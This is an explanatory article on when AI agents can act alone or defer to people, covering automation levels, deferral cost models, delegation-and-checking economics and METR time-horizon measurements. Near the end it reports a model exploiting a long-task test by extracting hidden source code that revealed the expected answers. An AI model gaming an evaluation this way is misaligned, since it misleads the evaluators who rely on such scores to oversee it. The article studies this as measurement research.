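# When AI can act alone and when it needs people: task properties, human-AI teams and collective intelligence

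## What it means for an AI system to act alone

An artificial intelligence (AI) system acts alone when it completes a task from start to finish without human involvement after the initial instruction. People have long left small tasks to machines in this way. An automatic gearbox, for example, changes gear without any action by the driver. AI systems that summarise long texts, write software or answer customers have widened the range of tasks that people might hand over entirely. Other tasks still need a person to specify the aim, check the result or take responsibility for the outcome. Whether a system can act alone depends partly on how capable it is and partly on the task: how long it takes, whether anyone can check the result, and how much harm an error would do.

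A task here is a piece of work that starts with an instruction and ends with a result, such as translating a contract or booking a flight. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the chapter *Automation* of their textbook on human-computer interaction, use "agent" more broadly, for any technology that can do things on its own. The narrower definition singles out systems whose errors can have real effects before anyone has seen them.

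Human involvement means any human step within the task, whether specifying, approving, correcting, deciding or taking over. The opening instruction does not count, since every delegated task starts with one. But if an agent booking a flight stops to ask whether its user would accept a layover, and the user answers, a person has taken part in the task. A user who repairs a faulty booking afterwards has also taken part, so a grade for the repaired booking measures the work of the user and agent together.

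### Whether it can, whether it should, and whether people let it

People often confuse three questions about a task: whether an AI system can do it alone, whether it should, and whether people let it. Trials can show whether the system can do the task, if it works without help and someone grades its output. Whether it should do the task also depends on the consequences of errors and on what the people affected will accept, so trials cannot settle that question. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits, gave two reasons why people would stay in automated systems whatever the gain in efficiency: automating some operations costs more than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

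Hornbæk and colleagues recount a 1997 debate that was also more about what software should do than what it could do. Pattie Maes argued for software agents that learn a user's habits and act unprompted. Ben Shneiderman preferred tools under the user's direct control, because users can then predict what will happen and feel in charge. The two later agreed that users should be able to manipulate agents directly, but this leaves open how often users should have to do so.

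What people let a system do alone can differ from what it can do and what it should do. Bainbridge knew of one plant that could run automatically, but managers had to be present through the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She also cites a 1972 observation that operators left most of the work to the computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Hornbæk and colleagues describe a study with a simulated crane in which people chose between automation and manual control according to how accurate they believed the automation was and how easily they could do the task themselves. People can overestimate or underestimate a system's accuracy, so how widely they use it is weak evidence of how well it works.

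### In, on and out of the loop

Three common phrases describe a person's position relative to a system's "loop", the cycle in which it takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out.

With a human in the loop, a person must act before the system does. A spell checker works this way when it underlines a doubtful word but changes nothing until the writer picks a replacement. With a human on the loop, the system acts without waiting, but a person watches and can intervene. In semi-automatic parking, for example, the car controls speed and steering while the driver can still brake. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone's involvement, as an automatic gearbox does. Debates about autonomous weapons use the same terms to distinguish a weapon that fires only on a person's order from one that fires unless a person stops it.

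When a person is on the loop, the system proceeds unless that person intervenes. If the driver never touches the brake, the car has parked itself, and by the definition above it has acted alone, though under supervision. The supervision helps only if the driver would notice trouble in time to stop the car. A person in the loop can be just as ineffective, because approval can become a formality through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

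A person's involvement can also change during a task. Hornbæk and colleagues compare this to riding a horse. On a familiar route, the rider gives the horse a goal and a loose rein, but when the horse goes wrong, the rider tightens the rein and guides each movement. The researchers apply the same idea to cars, where a person might set the destination, order a lane change, set the distance to the car ahead or steer. A driver can give up steering and still choose the destination, and many discussions of "autonomous" systems go wrong because they don't specify which of these tasks the machine has taken over.

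### Fitts's list

Engineers had to divide work between people and machines long before AI agents existed. In 1951, ten psychologists reported to the American board planning a new air-navigation and traffic-control system. The board could choose a fully automatic system that people mainly monitored, or one in which people kept the main responsibility and machines helped them. The report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951), approached the choice by listing what people did better and what machines did better.

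People, they concluded, surpassed the machines of the day in six ways:

- detecting very faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part
- reasoning inductively, from many observations to a general principle
- exercising judgment

Machines did better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (including calculation), and doing many things at once. Some of these comparisons rested on measurements. For example, pilots who had to level an aircraft by its instruments just after a blindfold was removed took about a second and a half on average to begin moving the controls. Other entries, such as judgment, were closer to informed opinion.

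Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and that warning has held up better than their list. They wrote that no one had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively. Machine-learning systems now routinely draw general patterns from masses of examples, and pathologists use one such system to help diagnose prostate cancer. Any list of human strengths is relative to the machines that exist when it is written.

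The report's advice on monitoring depended less on the machines of 1951. The psychologists argued that people grow bored and inattentive when little happens, and that someone who must take over in an emergency needs to have followed the traffic up to that moment. They therefore proposed reversing the usual arrangement so that machines would monitor people and, for instance, make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. They pointed out that railways had long relied on people to move trains and mainly on automatic equipment to prevent collisions. The chairman of the sponsoring committee noted in his foreword that readers might dispute the claim that people are poor monitors, and the psychologists called it a hypothesis that still needed testing in various work situations.

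### Levels and stages of automation

A list of relative strengths suggests assigning each function entirely to either the person or the machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined a problem that did not divide so neatly: how an operator's control of remote undersea vehicles, equipped with sensors and mechanical arms, changed with the degree of automation. It introduced a ten-step scale, which *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later took up. The scale is paraphrased below.

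| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Every decision |
| 2 | Presents all the options | Choosing among them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepting or rejecting it |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | Approving |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects within a set time | A veto |
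| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects to | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

Up to level 5 the person is in the loop, and at level 6 the person is on the loop. From level 7 upward the computer acts before anyone can object, and the levels differ mainly in what people find out. Hornbæk and colleagues place two aircraft safety systems on the scale. A system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground, which the pilot can ignore, is at level 4. A system that takes control if the pilot fails to act is somewhere from level 5 to level 8, depending on how much time it allows and when it informs the pilot.

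A single number cannot fully describe a system's autonomy, because the system may do one part of a task freely and another only with permission. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided automatable functions into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. The stages correspond to a simple model of how people process information, from the senses through perception and memory to choice and response. The distinction between analysis and decision matters most for human involvement. Analysis produces an estimate or a prediction, while a decision also requires an assumption, stated or not, about what the possible outcomes are worth.

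Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can collect invoices from the mailbox and read the amounts without telling anyone, which is close to level 10 for acquiring information. It can also compare each invoice with orders and deliveries on its own and report the mismatches, which is about level 7. Whether to pay now, wait or dispute the bill depends on how much cash the firm wants to keep this month and how much it values the supplier, and the owner may never have written either down. The agent might therefore suggest one course and leave the choice to the owner, which is level 4. For the payment itself, the owner might require approval for transfers above a certain sum and let the agent make smaller ones and report them afterwards.

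Whether this agent is autonomous depends on the stage. The owner makes the decision but does not control everything that happens before it. If the agent misses an invoice while collecting them, the owner never gets to decide about that one.

### What automation leaves for people

When a machine takes over part of a task, the person's part can change for the worse. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. In a typical plant, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Automation has removed the easy parts of the work, and with them the practice that made the difficult parts manageable.

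Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing around the target. A formerly skilled operator who now only monitors the process may have become inexperienced again, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator also lacks a feel for what the process is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, which the next generation would not have.

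Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a firm installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, even an attentive operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can at most judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

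Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on work in each shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, rather than a return to manual control. She also suggested automatic shutdown wherever stopping was simple and cheap. Operators cannot use simulators to rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. The most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. Bainbridge agreed with earlier writers that assigning people and machines the tasks each does best was no longer sufficient, because it ignores how people keep up their skills and motivation. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues had warned that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control, but they did not take the point further.

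This argument applies only partly to an agent that drafts contracts or writes software. Her examples come from plants and aircraft, where the process keeps running while the operator thinks, and she allowed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. A lawyer can take time over a draft contract, so her argument about time pressure is much weaker there. But even without time pressure, a lawyer who only reviews drafts gets less experience of writing them, and may become worse at noticing a missing clause.

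### A job is a bundle of tasks

Fitts and colleagues observed that problems in assigning work often become clearer once someone counts the different tasks a person performs and weighs the importance of each. Their example was a pilot landing by instruments, who had to compare the aircraft's course with its heading, choose a new heading and move the controls, all within a short time. Two methods, then recent, each took over a few of the pilot's tasks and left the rest to the pilot. In one, a radar operator on the ground tracked the approach and told the pilot which heading and rate of descent to fly. In the other, an onboard computer indicated how far to bank and pitch.

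Most jobs are bundles of this kind, so the question of whether AI can replace pilots or accountants is usually too coarse to answer. A more useful question is which of an accountant's tasks an agent could do alone, and at which stages. But the tasks in a job also support one another. In most of the control centres the psychologists examined, new boards for tracking flights hid the controller's work from the assistant, who could no longer help with much of it and learned little on the job. The psychologists thought the aviation authority might soon have to open special schools to teach what assistants had picked up by watching.

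## Weighing the cost of errors against the cost of human work

If an accountant checks every figure that an AI system produces, her firm saves little of her time. If she checks none of them, the firm pays for every mistake. Most formal work on when AI should act alone compares the expected costs of such choices, where an expected cost is the cost of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Under this approach, an AI system should defer, meaning pass a case to a person, when

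expected loss if the AI decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of the person's time

Under this rule, task properties such as length, familiarity and high stakes affect whether to leave a task to an AI system to the extent that they change one of these three quantities.

### From rejecting a case to deferring it

The earliest version of the rule ignored what happened to a case after the machine rejected it. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) studied pattern-recognition systems that can decline to answer. The more doubtful cases such a system rejects, the fewer errors it makes on the rest. In the usual statement of his rule, an error costs 1, a rejection costs a fixed amount c, and the system answers only if its probability of being right is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example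 of c = 0.2. The system then answers whenever that probability is above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. A system that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time will answer cases it should have rejected.

A fixed penalty for rejection assumes that whoever receives the rejected cases handles them all equally well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped this assumption in *Predict Responsibly* and called the result "learning to defer". They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on the non-pigmented kind. A simple reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it may be better to use the model's uncertain answer.

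Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors are equally serious and the expert's time is free, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. They also allow for a charge for each consultation. Their method uses past cases that include the expert's decisions to train two functions together, one that answers and one that decides whether the model or the expert should answer.

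Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to do well on every case. In an illustration by Mozannar and Sontag, the cases fall into two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A model trained by itself has to fit both groups and does badly. With joint training, the model leaves the larger group to the expert and learns the smaller one. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extended deferral to include choosing what paid information to give the expert, since a source that corrects one expert's mistakes may add little for another.

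To illustrate the rule, suppose an insurer uses an AI system to decide claims, and a wrong decision costs $200. On one claim, the system has a 10% chance of error. A claims handler would have a 3% chance and would need ten minutes, which costs $10. The other rows each change one number.

| Situation | Expected loss if the AI decides | Expected loss if the person decides, plus time | Who should decide |
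|---|---|---|---|
| As described | $20 | $6 + $10 = $16 | Person |
| The AI errs 7% of the time | $14 | $6 + $10 = $16 | AI |
| An error costs $100 | $10 | $3 + $10 = $13 | AI |
| The person errs 12% of the time | $20 | $24 + $10 = $34 | AI |

The system is as uncertain in the last row as in the first, but it should keep the claim rather than defer to a person. Deferral is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate minus the person's, multiplied by the cost of an error, exceeds the cost of the person's time. If the AI errs 10% of the time, the person errs 3% of the time, and the person's time costs $10, an error has to cost more than about $143. If the person is no more accurate than the AI, deferral doesn't reduce expected loss, however much an error costs.

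### Asking for help

An agent can also ask a person for a missing fact or a second opinion and then continue with the task. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) define the value of support as the probability that help would materially improve the agent's output. They prove that an agent trying to ask as rarely as possible, while seldom missing useful help, should ask whenever this probability is above a threshold. Low confidence alone is a poor reason to ask, because the people available may not know the answer either.

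The value of support is hard to estimate because the agent learns whether help would have made a difference only when it asks. Kiyani and colleagues' method therefore also asks for help in a small random share of the cases that the agent would otherwise handle alone. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical diagnosis, database questions, household planning and mathematics. With this method, the agent asked for support far less often than when the model decided for itself, and it missed useful support at a similar or lower rate.

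Engineers often use simpler rules. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent escalates to a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a set budget. This rule is easy to apply because nobody has to estimate how well the person would do. For the same reason, it would send the non-pigmented melanomas to the doctor, who is worse than the AI at recognising them.

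The cost of the person's time also varies, especially when one person oversees several agents. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) modeled this situation with separate costs for interrupting the person, getting an answer and delaying the task. A question that one agent could have answered from old records may hold up another agent's question that only the person can answer. They proved that no rule that looks at each task separately is optimal. Their alternative estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In simulations with three or four tasks, it cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. In the insurance example, the ten minutes would cost more than $10 if other agents were waiting for the same handler.

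### When the person chooses how hard to check

The models of deferral above take the person's accuracy as given. In much office work, though, the AI produces a draft and a worker decides how carefully to read it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability of delegating the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent on checking its output. The probability of success is

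p = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w

Each term is one way for the task to succeed:

- (1 − d)·p_w: the worker does the task by hand and gets it right. Working alone, the worker succeeds with probability p_w.
- d·p_a: the worker delegates the task and the AI gets it right, which it does with probability p_a.
- d·(1 − p_a)·φ(s)·p_w: the AI gets it wrong, the worker notices, and the worker then redoes the task successfully. The probability of noticing an error is φ(s).

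A worker who makes no effort catches none of the AI's errors, so φ(0) = 0. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and the share caught also depends on the worker's checking ability, α. In the main example, φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), so at full effort (s = 1) a worker with α = 1 catches two-thirds of the errors and one with α = 4 catches eight-ninths.

The cost of the work has a similar structure:

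cost = (1 − d)·C_w + d·[C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a)·φ(s)·C_w]

Here C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand, C_a is the cost of running the AI, and C_v(s) is the cost of checking. The last term is there because a worker who finds an error has to redo the task.

On tasks from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a result, while GPT-5 produced a draft in about four and a half minutes, according to *Counting the Bandages* (2026). Graders preferred the draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every draft once and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone. If every draft were good enough to use, it would go 3.56 times as fast, and a better model could barely raise that limit unless review also became quicker. These figures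 use grading time as a stand-in for review time, and the 1.12 estimate also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft (φ = 1).

In the model of Huang and colleagues, the worker and the employer value the outcome differently:

- Worker's utility: U_W = b_W·p − ℓ_W·(1 − p) − cost
- Employer's utility: U_I = b_I·p − ℓ_I·(1 − p) − ξ·cost

The benefit of success is b and the loss from failure is ℓ. The employer usually has more at stake in the result than the worker and bears only a fraction ξ of the worker's effort. But the worker chooses d and s, and the employer judges only the result.

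### A worked example

In the default example, the worker alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI alone 65%. Running the AI costs nothing, and checking costs s. For the worker, success is worth 8 and failure costs 6. For the employer, success is worth 14, failure costs 12, and ξ is 0.3. Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5(1 − β), where β measures efficiency, so the cost is 3 when β = 0.4.

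Suppose this worker delegates without checking. The chance of success drops by ten percentage points. The worker loses 0.10 × (8 + 6) = 1.4 from this drop but saves 3 in effort. The employer loses 0.10 × (14 + 12) = 2.6 and gains only 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from the saved effort. The worker therefore delegates even though the employer would prefer the task done by hand.

Whether the worker also checks depends on α. Redoing a failed task raises the worker's expected payoff by 0.75 × 14 − 3 = 7.5. The AI fails 35% of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 7.5 = 2.625 per task. The first bit of checking raises the detection rate by 2α per unit of effort, and each unit costs 1. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if 2α × 2.625 > 1, or α is above about 0.19.

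| Worker (β = 0.4) | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Success | Worker's utility | Employer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | None | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Poor checker (α below 0.19) | 0 | 0% | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Fair checker (α = 1) | 0.65 | 56% | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |
| Good checker (α = 4) | 0.45 | 78% | 86% | 4.7 | 9.9 |

All three workers who use the AI are better off than without it, but the employer is worse off when the poor checker uses it. The poor checker is reasoning correctly, because this worker would catch too few errors to make reading the draft worth the effort. So the employer can lose from delegation even without automation bias. The good checker puts in less effort than the fair one and still catches more errors.

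Huang and colleagues chose these values to make the effects easy to see. They plot checking ability only from 0 to 1, so the good checker here is well outside their range. The table illustrates how delegation can help or harm but doesn't predict how large the effect would be in a real workplace.

### Sudden changes in behaviour

For any given checking effort, the worker's utility changes linearly with the level of delegation, d, so the best choice is to delegate always or never. A small change in ability can switch the worker from one to the other.

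With the default values, this jump happens only to workers who are efficient at the task, with β of at least 0.72. They would rather do the work by hand than delegate without checking, but they switch to delegating with checking once they are good enough at checking. At β = 0.8, this happens when α reaches about 0.35. The worker goes from doing everything by hand to delegating everything and checking with an effort of 0.75. Success falls from 75% to 74%, and the employer's utility falls from 7.2 to 7.0. At this point, a small improvement in checking ability makes the results slightly worse, because the worker switches as soon as the effort saved makes up for the extra failures. At β = 0.4 there is no jump, since the worker delegates anyway and checking effort rises smoothly from zero once α passes 0.19.

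A better AI can make results worse in the same way. A worker with β = 0.8 who cannot catch any errors gets a utility of 3.5 from doing the task by hand and 3.1 from delegating it to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, delegating gives 3.8, so the worker switches. The success rate on the task then drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer's utility from 7.2 to 6.2.

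When Huang and colleagues added a cost that made partial delegation worthwhile, the switch became more gradual, but some workers still delegated in ways that harmed the employer. In their simulations, paying workers for checking reduced the problem, but an employer can do this only if it can observe the checking.

### Where task properties enter

Each property of a task changes one or more terms in the model.

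| Property of the task | What it changes | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, simple and short | Raises p_a, the AI's chance of success | Favours delegation |
| Cheap and reliable to check | Lowers C_v and raises φ | Favours delegation with checking |
| High stakes | Raises ℓ, the loss from failure | Favours more checking, or manual work if checking is weak |
| Easy to undo | Lowers ℓ | Favours delegation with less checking |
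| Depends on what only the person knows or wants | Lowers p_a relative to p_w | Favours manual work or asking |
| Slow for a person to do | Raises C_w | Favours delegation, but makes errors costlier to correct |

These effects depend on one another. For example, high stakes do little to protect a task if the person choosing the workflow doesn't bear the loss. In the worked example, the employer's loss from failure, ℓ_I, could rise a hundredfold without changing the worker's behaviour. A worker with β = 0.4 who cannot catch errors would return to manual work only if their own loss from failure, ℓ_W, rose from 6 to more than 22.

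The cost of checking also depends on how long the true outcome takes to appear. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this cost as the checker's wage multiplied by the delay before the outcome is known, divided by the checker's experience. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, whereas a venture capital investment may take years to fail, and whoever approved it remains at risk throughout. Experienced people can judge such work sooner but are paid more, so hiring them makes checking more expensive if their pay rises faster than their speed.

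### What the model leaves out

The model represents responsibility only as the worker's loss from failure. Huang and colleagues start by observing that a person usually remains responsible after handing work to an AI, but their equations would be the same if nobody could be held to account and the worker merely disliked failing. A patient may want a doctor to answer for a diagnosis even if the AI makes fewer errors, and the expected-cost rule leaves out that preference unless it is counted as a cost.

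The model also covers a single task and treats the worker's abilities as fixed, whereas Bainbridge's operators lost theirs without practice. Catalini and colleagues worry that junior staff will never become competent checkers, because they learn to check by doing the routine work that agents now take over. If they are right, delegation that is worthwhile today may lower α among future workers, an effect that the calculation for a single task leaves out.

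The model is probably too optimistic about errors. It assumes that after catching a mistake, the worker succeeds 75% of the time, just as on any other task. But the tasks an AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. If the good checker in the worked example succeeded on only half of the tasks where they caught a mistake, the same checking effort would give an overall success rate of 79% instead of 86%. The model also assumes that workers never replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues fitted it to data from a radiology experiment, they had to exclude the 4.9% of cases in which this seemed to have happened.

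Errors can also lead to further errors when an agent takes many actions in a row. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that reviewing only some actions can then be the best policy, because each unreviewed action makes the others more dangerous. If errors didn't spread, a firm should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of review, and otherwise review none. In the paper's examples with spreading errors, a firm should review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm from one is around 0.3 of the review cost, and more than nine-tenths when it is 0.8. The paper's formula assumes that review catches every error.

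Some evidence suggests that agents' errors cluster. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that earlier errors helped predict later ones, both in records of coding agents and in a benchmark of multi-step tasks. They call the analysis exploratory, and the coding sessions used to test the predictions contained only 52 errors. If the pattern holds, a person should watch an agent more closely just after it makes a mistake, even if its average error rate is low.

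A firm might try to avoid the cost of human checking by having a second AI system check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots, so that their agreement creates false confidence. If so, the second system will catch fewer of the first's errors than you would expect from its overall accuracy, because it tends to fail on the same cases.

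## How familiar, complex and long the task is

Whether to delegate a task depends heavily on p_a, the AI's chance of getting it right unaided, which Huang and colleagues take as given in their model. People usually guess p_a from the kind of task, and assume an agent can handle anything routine, simple or quick. These words cover five properties that are easy to confuse because most real tasks have several of them at once. For each property, the table gives a slightly artificial task that has only that one of the five.

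| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Someone can write down complete rules for doing it | Scoring one match under a league's new and peculiar points system |
| Familiar | The AI's training data contained many similar tasks | Judging whether a one-line film review is favourable |
| Complex | It has many parts that depend on one another | Moving one clue in a short detective story so that the solution still works |
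| Ambiguous | The goal is unclear | Choosing between two samples of a new fabric for a client who wants "something livelier" |
| Long | It would take a skilled person many hours | Transcribing 3,000 postcards in an obscure regional handwriting |

### From written rules to learned examples

Economists long used how familiar a task is to predict whether computers would take it over. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and assist them in other tasks. By their definition, record-keeping and repetitive assembly were routine. Legal writing, medical diagnosis and truck driving were non-routine, because nobody could spell out the rules to program. The distinction fitted the American data well. Industries that adopted computers faster also moved faster from routine work to non-routine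 analysis and communication.

Language models broke the distinction from both sides. A model learns to draft contracts from a vast number of existing documents, so nobody has to write the rules of contract drafting. But complete rules no longer guarantee a correct result either. A model can read the league's points system and still add up the score wrongly, whereas a ten-line program would get it right every time. (An agent that can run code may solve this by writing the program.)

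Familiarity is now often a better guide than routineness, but it is harder to observe. Developers seldom publish their training data, so users have to guess how many similar tasks a model has seen. A model can also be well trained on a kind of task but have no information about the case at hand. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes this point about its own tests in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or experience with a particular body of code. An agent usually starts without these, like a freelancer on the first day.

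### Complexity and ambiguity

The postcards take a long time to transcribe, but a hundred people could share them and finish in a day. METR doesn't count such work as a long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. So when METR reports that an agent can do longer tasks, this partly means that the agent can do more complex ones.

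An agent can be good at complex work and still handle ambiguity badly. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested had solved. But it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and focused on the wrong information.

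METR found a similar weakness in much older models. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, reviewed a sample of failed attempts and noticed that agents struggled in "messier" surroundings, where they got no clear feedback or had to search for information they hadn't been given. In November 2026, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing tests is both open-ended and hard to judge, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the unclear goal.

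### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, a mistake at any step ruins the result, and the agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of how earlier steps went. Its chance of completing the task is then pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 69-step task about half the time, and a 100-step task about 37% of the time.

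Small gains in reliability therefore matter a lot for long tasks. Cutting the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at a given success rate. This is one reason a model that seems only slightly better in conversation can be much better as an agent.

The formula underestimates any agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs a share r of those errors, its effective error rate is 1% × (1 − r).

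| Share of errors repaired | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 1% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 8% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 61% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors does as well over 500 steps as one that repairs 50% does over 100. Kwa and colleagues saw signs that models are getting better at repairing errors when they compared 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from 2023 with 32 by a later model. The later model was much more likely to try something different after a mistake, while the older one tended to repeat the action that had failed.

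An agent can fix a mistake only if it finds out that something is wrong. A program that crashes gives the agent an error message. But if the agent misunderstands which customers a report should cover, every later step can run smoothly and the report will still be wrong. This is probably why agents do worse without clear feedback, even when the steps are no harder. The formula can also overestimate the chance of success, because one mistake can make the next more likely. Yan and colleagues saw signs of this in their records of coding agents.

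### Measuring length in human working time

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Counting steps is impractical because one agent may write a whole program in a single action while another writes it line by line. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, that it completes at a stated success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works. When the agent succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

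To estimate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes the curve as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the 50% horizon overstates the length of task that an agent can do dependably.

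Those headline figures have grown quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. In METR's original data, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months.

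By 2026 the best agents had become too capable for the test to measure precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about five hours to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR stressed that this measurement was extremely noisy. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended on how METR scored attempts in which the model exploited the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports 11.3 hours if these attempts count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these three estimates robust.

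METR warned in May 2026 that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR still found exponential growth in some abilities, but judgment lagged behind coding.

The human times are uncertain too. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. METR also averages only people's successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less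 than 10% in every variation.

The difficulty of a task for an AI doesn't always rise at a constant rate with the time the task takes people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

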